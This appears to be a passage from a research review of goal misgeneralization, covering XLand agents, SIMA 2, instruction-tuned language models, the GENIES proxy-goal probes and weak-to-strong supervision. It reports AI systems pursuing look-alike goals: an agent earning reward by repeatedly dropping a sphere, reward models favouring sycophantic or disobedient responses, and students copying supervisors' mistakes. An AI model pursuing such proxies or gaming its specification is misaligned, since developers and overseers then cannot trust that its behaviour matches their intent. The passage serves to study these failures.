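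The final agent earned no reward in some games. Most of these required it to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which Stooke and colleagues judged impossible even for a human. In another, a rare fault in the physics simulation had put the object out of reach. When the researchers removed the impossible tasks, the agent earned some reward in all the others.

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of which the generator would rarely or never have produced. The final agent earned some reward in 36 of them, and its average return across all 42 was 585 out of a possible 900. One task was a version of Capture the Flag, where a player has to bring the opponent's cube back to its own base while its own cube is there. The fourth-generation agent reached the opponent's cube but often couldn't find its way back to its base, whereas the final agent usually could.

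In hide and seek, the same trained network played both roles. As the seeker, it followed the other player closely and rarely lost sight of it. As the hider, it moved away from the other player, often up a ramp and to the opposite side of a platform. Both roles had the same movement rules, so the change in behavior must have come from the goal the network received.

In another episode, the agent's goal had three options joined by "or", including putting a black pyramid on an orange floor and putting the pyramid near a yellow sphere. At first, the agent could see the pyramid and the orange floor, but not the sphere. The network estimates how much reward it could get from each option and from the whole goal, and its estimate for the whole goal was initially closest to its estimate for the orange floor option. After about 2.5 seconds, the sphere came into view and the estimate for the sphere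 option rose sharply. The agent then took the pyramid to the sphere.

### Changing the goal in the middle of an episode

An agent's goal never changed within a training episode, so "satisfy the goal shown now" and "satisfy the goal shown at the start" called for the same behavior. Similarly, in the original CoinRun levels, going to the coin meant going to the right-hand end. Stooke and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes between following the current goal and following the initial one.

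The researchers took 500 games from the test set in which the goal was a single predicate, and ran episodes one and a half times the usual length. They gave the agent one goal for the first third of the episode, then replaced it with another and measured the agent's score over the remaining 900 steps. To keep the test simple, the other players stood still. The researchers also ran the agent with its memory reset at the moment of the switch, as if a new episode had begun. The agent scored almost exactly the same whether or not its memory was reset.

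This is the strongest evidence of correct goal generalization in the XLand study. The proxy fitted the training episodes perfectly, the agent's goal had never changed before, and the agent remained competent after the change. The goals themselves were simple and probably familiar, so the result shows more about how the agent responds to a new kind of change than about how well it understands a new goal.

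The design of the network may explain much of this success. Its memory takes in images and readings from the avatar but not the goal, which enters after the memory, in a part of the network that stores nothing from one step to the next. The network therefore has no direct record of an earlier goal. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this separation may let the agent react so easily to a new goal. An agent that stored its goal in memory might have kept pursuing the old one, but the experiment did not include such an agent for comparison.

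### An internal signal for success

The agent never observes its reward, so it can only tell that it has succeeded by comparing what it sees with its formula. Stooke and colleagues looked for signs of this comparison inside the network. They recorded its internal activity at 180,000 moments of play and grouped similar patterns into 900 clusters, without using information about which moments were rewarded. They then checked whether the clusters corresponded to facts about the game.

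A fact counted as represented if its truth could be predicted from the cluster alone with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy when the fact is true and when it is false, so always giving the more common answer scores only 50%. Being in a rewarding state passed this test, as did a stricter version in which the network also had to predict correctly every predicate in the option it was pursuing. The network did not represent the truth of every predicate in the whole goal, which suggests that it mainly tracks the option it is pursuing.

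The training procedure directly encouraged part of this result, because the network had to predict which predicates in its goal were currently true, besides learning from the reward. The clusters show only that the information was present, not that the agent used it to choose its actions. Mini and colleagues had stronger evidence that their maze agent used the information in its network, because changing the cheese signal changed the agent's route.

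The agent's behavior in one puzzle suggests that it uses the goal it is given. It had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one without letting the black and yellow cubes be near each other. The solution is to line them up with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first brought all three together, then rearranged them repeatedly. After about 50 seconds it came upon an arrangement that satisfied the goal, looked at it and left the cubes where they were. An agent that moved cubes around regardless of its goal would probably have kept going. However, this was a single episode, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

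### What the agent could not do

In six of the 42 hand-written tasks, the final agent never earned any reward. In one, it had to reach an object across a chasm by building a ramp, but it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a place the agent couldn't escape, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that it behaved as if it could not be trapped. The agent could reach the object in a version with a smaller gap. The original failure looks like one of capability, since the agent seems to have been trying to reach the right object but lacked the knowledge or skill to get there.

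The agent's failures at climbing were also capability failures. It failed when it had to build several ramps to get from floor to floor, and it earned nothing in another task that required it to reach a higher floor using objects. It could sometimes build a single ramp, but not reliably. In a world with no ramp to the upper floor, it threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the edge, froze the slab in place and walked up it.

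The "following" tasks are harder to classify. The other player was programmed to follow the agent, and the agent had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent never managed this, because it did not test how the other player responded to different movements. Nothing suggests that it was competently pursuing another goal, so this is again best described as a capability failure. But after 100 million further training steps on the easier version, which took about 30 minutes, the agent earned reward consistently. Under Shah and colleagues' provisional standard, the agent would count as having been capable all along if this was only a little further tuning. It is a lot of practice at one task, but only 0.05% of the 200 billion steps DeepMind reports for each agent's earlier training.

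### Choices the goal leaves open

In "Stop rolling", a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is off the bottom floor and the agent isn't holding it. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward for the brief moments it was falling. The final agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down. It often trapped the sphere between its body and a wall, then earned reward for the rest of the episode without moving.

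Lifting and dropping the sphere satisfies the formula, even though it looks like cheating, because a falling sphere is neither held nor on the floor. The fourth-generation agent was therefore pursuing the goal it had been given, though less effectively than its successor. Blocking the sphere happened to satisfy both the formula and the task's name, and it earned more reward. If the designers wanted the sphere to stay still on the slope, their formula left out part of what they wanted, and even an agent that follows every formula perfectly could disappoint them.

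In an experiment on conflict between players, agents developed a tendency that their goal did not require. One player could meet its goal by putting either a purple or a yellow sphere on an orange floor, while the other needed to put the yellow sphere on a gray floor. Both spheres were equally far away, so the first player's only reason to prefer the purple one was to avoid competing for the yellow. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the final agent at different points in its training, paired them in every combination, and ran 1,000 episodes for each pairing. When an agent played with a copy of itself, later copies avoided the conflict more often than earlier ones, although this did not necessarily increase their return.

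Both choices satisfied the first player's goal, so this is neither a failure to pursue the goal nor evidence of success. A habit of staying out of other players' way may have helped the agent in the competitive games of training and carried over to this one. Whatever the reason for the habit, training influenced how the agent behaved where the formula didn't specify what to do. The habit was harmless here, but training could produce a harmful one in the same way, and a high score on the stated goal wouldn't reveal it. In its summary, DeepMind warns against reading intentions into the agents' behavior, which often looked accidental even when it recurred consistently.

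### Adapting over several trials

The XLand agents had one attempt at each new task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) describes a successor, AdA, trained to improve over several attempts. The new version of XLand added rules about what happens when certain objects touch, and the agent did not always know these rules in advance. AdA remembered its earlier attempts at the same task and used them to choose what to try next, without further changes to its network. On tasks kept out of training, it adapted within a few attempts, about as quickly as human players.

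Unlike the first XLand agents, AdA received its past rewards as an input, so it could learn from them during a test. It still received its goal, but had to discover how to reach it in a world with unfamiliar rules. Its results are therefore stronger evidence about exploration than about inferring what its designers wanted.

### Goals in ordinary language

XLand's goals come from a fixed vocabulary, and its worlds are all made of similar parts. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tested a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in everyday language in commercial video games. The agent sees the same screen as a human player and acts through a keyboard and mouse. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, could follow short instructions such as "Go to the campfire", but it had learned language almost entirely from descriptions of gameplay. SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, fine-tuned on recordings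 of people playing and on other material. It was then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcomes a program could check.

The SIMA Team trained the agent in three research environments and seven commercial games. For testing, it kept two other games out of the agent's gameplay training: ASKA, in which players build a Viking village, and Minecraft. The Minecraft test used 50 tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2's success rate was over 10% higher than SIMA 1's in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 1 completed only two kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 kinds.

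For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited video game players who had never played ASKA or Minecraft. On their first attempts, they succeeded in about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team describes its agent as approaching their level, but cautions against a direct comparison. The people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored badly. Poor exploration is a capability failure, and the low human scores suggest that many of the agent's other failures may also have happened because the tasks were hard.

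ASKA is a cleaner test than Minecraft. Gemini had learned a great deal about Minecraft from its general training, even though SIMA 2 had not practiced playing it. Gemini probably knew much less about ASKA, which only became available in June 2024. General knowledge alone was not enough to play, however. Without the gameplay training, two Gemini models succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments.

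SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although all its gameplay training had been in English. It interpreted emojis of an ax and a tree as an instruction to chop down a tree. When a user asked it to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red house and went there. The SIMA Team presents these as demonstrations and gives no success rates, so they show that the agent can follow such instructions but not how reliably.

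SIMA 2 followed instructions in French even though its gameplay data was in English. An agent that had only learned to connect particular English phrases with particular actions could not have done this. SIMA 2 acted on the meaning of the instructions, most likely because Gemini had been trained on text in many languages.

### Following a stated goal and inferring an unstated one

The CoinRun agent had to infer its goal from the reward, while XLand agents and SIMA 2 are told theirs. Their success shows that a trained agent can follow instructions, but an agent that does this well might still infer the wrong goal from a reward when nobody states the goal.

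The objection is largely correct. None of the XLand tests withheld the formula and left the agent to infer what its designers wanted. The SIMA 2 results in unfamiliar games don't test this either, because every task came with an instruction.

However, the agents had to learn from reward what it means to follow a goal. To an untrained network, an XLand formula is just a pattern of numbers, and nobody programmed the agents to act so that the formula becomes true. They learned to do this because it earned reward, but training could have produced a simpler rule that earned nearly as much, such as "approach anything the formula mentions". That rule works when the goal is to be near a cube, but other tasks require different behavior.

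| Task | Goal | An agent that approaches anything mentioned | The final XLand agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cube | Be near the cube | Goes to the cube and succeeds | Earned reward |
| Hide and seek, as hider | Keep out of the opponent's sight | Goes toward the opponent | Moved away from the opponent |
| Three-cube puzzle | Keep the purple cube near two others that are apart | Goes to the cubes but has no reason to arrange them | Rearranged the cubes, then stopped |
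| Rock-paper-scissors with spheres | Hold a sphere that the opponent's does not beat | Goes to any sphere, including a losing one | Took the opponent's sphere |

Hide and seek is the clearest of these tests, because an agent following the proxy would have done almost the opposite of what this agent did. Goals about two objects also provide evidence against the proxy. To put a yellow sphere near a purple pyramid, an agent has to carry one to the other, and visiting each in turn earns no reward. The agent outperformed the researchers' comparison players by a larger margin on these goals than on goals about the player itself, such as holding a sphere.

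The rock-paper-scissors game shows that an earlier agent had not fully learned the intended rule. In the version in the table, the opponent always tried to hold the yellow sphere, which beats the black one. The fourth-generation agent seemed to pick up any available sphere at random, so it sometimes chose black and earned nothing. An agent that ignored the part of its formula about the opponent would be expected to do this, but an agent that couldn't keep track of what the opponent was holding would behave in much the same way. The final agent stole the yellow sphere rather than deliberately going for the purple one, which would also have won.

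The training tasks help explain why the final agent didn't learn to "approach anything mentioned". They included negated predicates, goals about pairs of objects and goals with several conditions, so an agent following that proxy would have lost reward in many of them, as it would in CoinRun levels with randomly placed coins. XLand's designers didn't have to anticipate this proxy, because the variety of formulas automatically produced tasks that distinguished it from the intended goal. That variety gave no protection against "satisfy the goal shown at the start", which earned full reward in every training episode. The agent's design is the likelier explanation for its success in that case.

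SIMA 2 could have learned a different proxy, "do what players usually do in this situation". In some of its training data, people played freely and described their actions only afterwards. An agent could imitate much of this play from the screen alone, since someone standing next to a tree with an ax is probably about to chop it down. The SIMA Team also collected data in which one person followed another's instructions, which ties the actions more closely to the words. Some of its evaluations require the agent to complete a sequence of instructions in order, and some tasks limit how much it may do after finishing. An agent that kept playing as usual would tend to fail those tasks.

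## Instruction-tuned language models on unseen tasks and languages

An instruction-tuned language model resembles a goal-conditioned agent whose goals are written as ordinary sentences. Its developers want it to follow each instruction, including kinds of instruction absent from the tuning data. During tuning, however, a model could score nearly as well by learning to answer each familiar type of question, or by preferring whatever reply looks most natural. Researchers have tested for such shortcuts by leaving whole types of task, and sometimes whole languages, out of the tuning data.

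### Removing whole types of task

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. To test a cluster, they tuned a separate model on the other clusters, then gave it the held-out tasks with an instruction but no worked examples. New examples of a familiar task would be a weaker test, because a model tuned to label movie reviews as positive or negative can label new reviews without using the instruction.

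One of these clusters was natural language inference, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Paraphrase detection is a similar task, so the researchers also removed the paraphrase cluster when they tested inference. They acknowledge that sorting tasks into types is partly subjective.

The researchers started from a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), pretrained on web pages, dialog and Wikipedia. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Some templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a movie review instead of judging one. They called the tuned model FLAN. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same model before tuning and of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model without instruction tuning.

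| Test | Guessing | Before tuning | FLAN | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 3 (inference) | 33.3% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 34.5% |
| RTE (inference) | 50.0% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 63.5% |
| OpenBookQA (reading comprehension) | 25.0% | 41.8% | 77.4% | 57.6% |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.0% | 68.3% | 67.3% | 70.2% |

With the best wording for each dataset, FLAN outperformed GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Comparing FLAN with the untuned model shows the effect of tuning more clearly, because both had the same pretraining. Tuning did not help on Winogrande, where the model must choose which of two nouns fits a blank in a sentence. A model already learns to continue sentences during pretraining, so the instruction adds little. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks of this kind.

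Most of these are held-out tests, but one follow-up experiment came closer to a distinguishing test. Practice on many tasks might improve a model's answers even if it never learned to use the instructions. To check this, Wei and colleagues tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs labeled only with the name of the task and dataset. They gave both models ordinary instructions for tasks from four clusters left out of training. The first model averaged 37.3 and the second 46.6, while FLAN averaged 55.2. Practice alone therefore doesn't explain FLAN's success, although the result doesn't show how closely the model follows an instruction's meaning.

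### Model size and the wording of instructions

Wei and colleagues applied FLAN's training method to models of five sizes. Performance on task clusters held out of training improved at 68 and 137 billion parameters but fell at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggest that learning about 40 tuning tasks may use up a small model's entire capacity, which would make the decline a capability failure. A small model might also have learned to treat every new request as one of the tasks it had practiced, which would be closer to a proxy goal. The accuracy scores are consistent with both explanations.

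The size threshold did not apply to every model. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained an 11-billion-parameter model called T0 and found that a 3-billion-parameter version also improved on new tasks. They point to two differences from FLAN. Their starting model had first learned to fill in missing pieces of text, and their instructions were more varied. Thirty-six contributors wrote the instructions, often in an informal style. In one prompt, the writer poses as an administrator of a question-and-answer website who wants to know whether two posts can be merged.

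Sanh and colleagues tested a single model, T0, on four types of task excluded from its training: inference, coreference, sentence completion and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, although GPT-3 was about 16 times as large. T0 also seemed less sensitive to wording. Nine of the ten versions of the RTE instruction given to GPT-3 produced accuracy close to guessing, with a median of 52.96%.

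On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.65% to 57.93% when the researchers left out the instruction. The lower score therefore understated what the model could do. Sanh and colleagues claim only that training with instructions helps, and take no position on why.

### Requests that were rare in the tuning data

FLAN and T0 learned from datasets that researchers had built for other purposes, whereas OpenAI's InstructGPT learned mainly from requests customers had sent to earlier models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Human labelers first wrote good responses for the model to imitate. They then ranked alternative responses, and the researchers trained a *reward model* to predict which response a labeler would prefer. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning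 to tune the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

The requests used to tune InstructGPT were mostly in English, and few concerned programming, but the model could still summarize code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could perform these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting and usually did not follow such instructions. The ability was therefore present before tuning, which made the model more likely to use it when asked. This makes the case more relevant to goals than an ordinary gain in accuracy, but the evidence is a set of examples without a success rate, so the model may have failed often.

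The numerical results come from requests by customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples in its prompt. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is evidence against the model having learned one proxy goal, pleasing the particular people who supplied the ratings, though the new labelers were doing the same job and may have had similar tastes.

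Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 collections and tested the resulting models on customer requests. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against a model trained only to imitate labelers' written responses, while the FLAN version won 29.8% and the T0 version 26.8%. Tuning on these collections had generalized to held-out clusters of academic tasks, but it had not prepared the models for what customers wanted. Open-ended writing made up 45.6% of customer requests, and classification only 3.5%.

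### Training in English and testing in other languages

Changing the language of a request is a useful test because it keeps the meaning but replaces nearly all the words. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), Muennighoff and colleagues tuned multilingual models on English tasks with English instructions. The models improved at new tasks in languages that had appeared only in their pretraining data. Tuning on tasks in many languages, still with English instructions, improved the results further. SIMA 2 later showed similar transfer when it followed instructions in languages absent from its gameplay training.

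In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024), Li and colleagues trained multilingual models on pairs of English continuations to prefer the non-toxic one over the toxic one. In mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the probability of producing a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. A model that had only learned to avoid certain English words would not have changed this much in other languages.

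Li and colleagues contrast this result with earlier studies in which other kinds of safety training carried over to new languages only to a limited extent. Continuing a text without abuse is a simpler goal than deciding which requests to refuse. To refuse correctly, a model has to understand what the user wants and recognize the harm in it, so a failure in an unfamiliar language may come from poor comprehension or from a refusal habit tied to English phrasing.

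### Separating instruction following from its look-alikes

The strongest evidence that these successes don't prove the models learned a goal comes from Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. Earlier studies had given them reason to be suspicious. Webson and Pavlick had tuned models on deliberately irrelevant or misleading instructions, and these models did about as well as models tuned on normal ones. Jang and colleagues had found that instruction-tuned models gave correct answers even when told to give incorrect ones.

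Clymer and colleagues studied reward models, which are easier to score than models that write text. Their reward model read an instruction and two responses and had to choose the response that followed the instruction better. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They built the reward model from the language model LLaMA-30B. For each of 69 pairs of datasets, they tuned it on one dataset (the source) and tested it on the other (the target).

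Some pairs were large, or "extreme," shifts from one skill to another, from easy to hard problems, from English to Spanish, or from ordinary programming questions to questions in a made-up variant of Python. Others were "probing" shifts, which the researchers designed to distinguish the intended goal from particular look-alike goals. In one, the instruction offers the responder 100 dollars to disobey it. A judge of instruction following should ignore the offer, while a judge that favors what a person might plausibly do could prefer the disobedient response.

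A low score could also mean that the model can't do the target task. Clymer and colleagues therefore tuned the model directly on up to 650 examples of the target task and used its accuracy afterwards, $T$, as an estimate of its capability. For some tests, they used a version of the target data from which they had removed cues that would give the answer away. If $S$ is the accuracy on the target after tuning only on the source, then

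$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}$$

is roughly the share of the answers within the model's ability that it got right. This resembles Shah and colleagues' standard for whether a system was capable of the intended goal, since it asks what a little further tuning would achieve.

On the extreme shifts, elicitation averaged 85%. A reward model tuned on Python programming reached 84% accuracy on questions about US history (90% in the study's appendix), and tuning on ordinary Python gave 96% elicitation in the made-up variant. On the probing shifts, elicitation averaged only 53%. Even models tuned on the same source data could succeed on an extreme shift and fail on a probing one. The table gives examples.

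| Source | Target | Accuracy | Natural-text rule | After tuning on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Rewards offered for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% |
| Python code | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Python code | Science questions that request a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Pattern puzzles | Logic questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100.0% |
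| Pattern puzzles | A test of sycophancy (pandering to the user) | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

The low scores probably don't reflect a lack of capability, because the last column shows that with a few hundred suitable examples, the model could tell right responses from wrong ones almost every time. After tuning on pattern puzzles alone, it chose the wrong response to most of the logic questions, which is worse than guessing. Tuning on the same puzzles succeeded on the sycophancy test, so even narrow, artificial training data can lead to the intended behavior on a test meant to reveal a look-alike goal.

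### The preference for text that resembles the internet

The "natural-text rule" in the table is a baseline that involves no tuning. It chooses the response that the pretrained model finds more probable. For an instruction $p$ and a response $r$, the rule calculates

$$L(r) = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t \in r} \log P(t \mid p)$$

where $t$ runs over the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), $|r|$ is their number, and $P(t \mid p)$ is the probability the model gives to each token. The response with the higher average wins. Researchers call such text low in *perplexity*, meaning that it surprises the model little, usually because similar text was common in pretraining.

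Across all 69 shifts, the tuned reward model was right on 66% of the target examples but agreed with the natural-text rule on 70%, so it predicted which response looked natural slightly better than which one followed the instruction. The tuned model also tended to do badly on the shifts where the rule did badly, with a correlation of 0.7. This weakens the evidence from the extreme shifts, because obedient and competent responses often look more natural there, and a model that favored natural text would also have done well.

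In the wrong-answer test, the tuned model scored 42.4%, which is below chance but 24 points above the rule's 18.4%. Tuning had moved the model toward following the instruction, but not far enough to pass. Clymer and colleagues measure this kind of progress with *differential elicitation*, $(S - Z)/T$, where $Z$ is the rule's accuracy. A model can therefore fail a test and still have a positive value. The value was 0.15 for Spanish responses after tuning on general English instructions and exam questions, which means the tuning carried over to some extent beyond what the rule would have achieved.

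It is unclear why the tuned model resembles the rule. The simplest explanation is that "prefer natural text" was a proxy that fitted the training data, since the rule was right on 78% of source examples in the extreme shifts and 67% in the probing shifts. If so, models should copy the rule's mistakes more often when the rule was more accurate on their source data, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues then trained models on some of the target datasets where the rule was usually wrong. The link between the rule's accuracy and the tuned model's accuracy disappeared, but it did not reverse, as it might have if the models had learned to prefer unnatural text.

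They offer another explanation, though they consider their evidence for it weak. Pretraining may make certain characters or styles prominent in the network, such as a helpful or agreeable person, and tuning may select one of these instead of instruction following. The chosen response would then look natural because people like that write much of the text on the internet. On this account, the reward model tracks a type of writer and doesn't track probability directly.

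Increasing model size from 3 to 30 billion parameters did not solve the problem. Accuracy improved on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probing ones, and larger models shared the rule's mistakes more often. This range is narrow and the models date from 2023, so the results can't settle how models far above 30 billion parameters would behave. The study is also limited because reward models may generalize differently from models that write responses, and because ChatGPT wrote much of the test data. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time on average, but only 61% in one of them.

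### Adding a few examples that separate the goals

Clymer and colleagues also mixed target examples into the source data, much as Langosco and colleagues had placed the coin randomly in a few CoinRun levels. Replacing 6 of about 650 training examples dramatically improved performance on a sycophancy test after tuning on general instructions and exam questions. The same change made less difference on other shifts.

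The reward model relied on length more persistently than on any other cue. The better response was always the shorter one in the source data for this test and always the longer one in the target data. The model continued to favor short responses even when 10% of its training examples contradicted that preference. Its training loss fell almost to zero, so it was getting those examples right. Clymer and colleagues suggest that it may have memorized them rather than giving up the length rule. A CoinRun agent would have more difficulty memorizing the levels with randomly placed coins, because training generates so many of them.

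The researchers built a benchmark from 15 varied shifts on which standard tuning did badly, and compared several ways of adapting the model. The best was *mass mean shift*, which averages the network's internal activity for good responses and subtracts the average for bad ones. It then judges a new pair of responses by which lies further in the direction of that difference. Its average differential elicitation was 12%, against 4% for standard tuning and about 48% for a model using its full capability. Much of the advantage came from the length test, where standard tuning scored 0 and mass mean shift 0.63. Random guessing scored 0.52 there, so most of that gain came from abandoning the wrong rule and only a little from finding the right one. On 6 of the 15 shifts, mass mean shift was close to guessing or worse.

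### What counts as unseen

In XLand, DeepMind could keep a game out of training by programming the task generator to reject it. Developers don't have the same control over a language model's pretraining text. FLAN's starting model was trained on 2.49 trillion tokens, and Wei and colleagues found many fragments of their test questions when they searched this text for matches, usually of about 13 words. In the first round of ANLI, only 1.4% of the examples had no overlap with the pretraining text.

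Most of the overlap in that test was in the background passages, which came from Wikipedia, rather than in the statements the model had to judge. The researchers also calculated FLAN's scores on the clean examples alone. They found no pattern of lower accuracy across the datasets, which would be expected if memorized answers had inflated its results. Four tests showed a drop of more than 1%. The largest, 11.2%, was in the second round of ANLI, which had only 21 clean examples, too few for a reliable comparison.

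A search for matching fragments can show that a model has seen a particular question, but not whether it has practiced that type of task. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions and answers, which amount to training data for question answering. They suspect that such material plays a large role in what language models can do without further training. A type of task absent from instruction tuning may therefore be familiar from pretraining. The same applies to languages, since about 10% of the pretraining data for FLAN's starting model was not in English.

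Whether a model saw a task during pretraining matters less for questions about its goals than for questions about its skill. A model must have an ability before we can test whether it uses that ability when instructed, and familiarity with the task helps rule out capability failure. Comparing a model before and after tuning also removes much of the problem, because both versions have seen the same pretraining text. However, the situation in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behavior must be new. If the pretraining text included many examples of people correctly following that kind of instruction, the model may be imitating them, and its success would give little reason to expect the same behavior where no such examples exist.

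### Whether tuning teaches a goal or brings one out

Instruction tuning involves much less training than pretraining. FLAN's tuning took less than 2% as many steps. Clymer and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that fine-tuning mostly brings out concepts a model already has. InstructGPT's success with code fits this view, since GPT-3 could already do the coding tasks with the right prompt.

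Another experiment by Wei and colleagues supports this. They used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains only a short sequence of numbers placed before the input. On the RTE inference test, the original model reached 52.4% with 32 training examples and 82.0% with the full training set, so the network already had the ability and a suitable prefix could bring it out. FLAN, whose instruction tuning included no inference tasks, reached 83.0% with 32 examples. Instruction tuning had made it possible to bring out the ability with far fewer examples.

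Tuning can also teach a model a new skill. LLaMA-7B, a smaller relative of the model used for GENIES, scored 99% on hard puzzles about ranking materials by density after tuning on similar ones. Clymer and colleagues suspect that it learned a method specific to those puzzles, because the task is simple enough for a network to learn from scratch. High accuracy after tuning on the target therefore only imperfectly measures what the model could do before, and the model may have lacked the necessary skill in some of the failures they attribute to poor elicitation.

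If tuning mainly selects among concepts the model learned in pretraining, a few thousand good examples could teach it to follow instructions across many tasks and languages. Weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, depends on a similar possibility. But a pretrained model also represents agreeable people, common misconceptions and plausible-sounding answers, and ordinary tuning data often rewards attention to these too. Pretraining therefore makes the intended goal available for tuning to select, along with many proxies that an agent trained only on CoinRun could never have formed.

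## Language models trained on flawed or easy labels and tested beyond them

When developers fine-tune a model on labels that contain mistakes, they intend it to give the right answer. It could instead learn a proxy goal of reproducing whatever its supervisor would have said, like the code-checking model in Friedl and colleagues' example. A researcher who has the true answers can test which goal the model learned by checking its answers on the items the supervisor got wrong.

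The training data also favors the proxy. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent lost no reward by seeking the coin. Here, if the supervisor labels 60% of the items correctly, a model that always gives the right answer contradicts 40% of its training labels, and the training algorithm counts each contradiction as an error. A model that imitated the supervisor perfectly would make no such errors. If the model still comes to favor right answers, something other than the labels must have caused it.

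### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned that people will one day have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. To study this problem early, they had a small language model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the more capable system.

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label a fresh set of items. Its accuracy is the *weak performance*.
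2. They fine-tuned the large model, called the student, on the small model's labels. Its accuracy is the *weak-to-strong performance*.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. This is the *strong ceiling*.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measure it by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

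$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points and recovered 75% of the gap. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

A high PGR doesn't show that the student has stopped imitating the supervisor. In this example, with 100 yes-or-no questions, the supervisor gets 40 wrong and the student gets 25 wrong. Anywhere from none to all of the student's 25 mistakes could be copies of the supervisor's. To find out how many are, researchers have to look separately at the student's answers to the questions the supervisor got wrong.

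### Results on language, chess and reward modeling

Burns and colleagues tested pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles where the model had to find the best next move, and on the human comparisons OpenAI had used to train reward models for ChatGPT. The largest model had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

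| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | Best remedy tried |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence" term in training raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some narrow gaps | Training a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, helped the largest students most |
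| ChatGPT reward modeling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the conversations added roughly 10 to 20 points |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing. The poor result on reward modeling, which is similar to Clymer and colleagues' findings, matters because training on human feedback depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people.

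The chess results also show a weakness in PGR. Training on labels from very weak supervisors made some students worse at finding good moves than the same model with no fine-tuning. Their PGR could still be positive, because a student only has to beat its supervisor to get a positive score.

### How much students copy their supervisors' mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured how often each student gave the same answer as its supervisor. With ordinary fine-tuning, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have been copying some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had the same training objective and more capacity to fit the labels.

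Large students could still learn to copy their supervisor's errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 5 points in reward modeling and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that peak required the correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

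Their confidence term works against this copying. Let $f(x)$ be the student's predicted probability of "yes" for item $x$, $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's, and $\hat{f}(x)$ the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The training loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}(x)\big)$$

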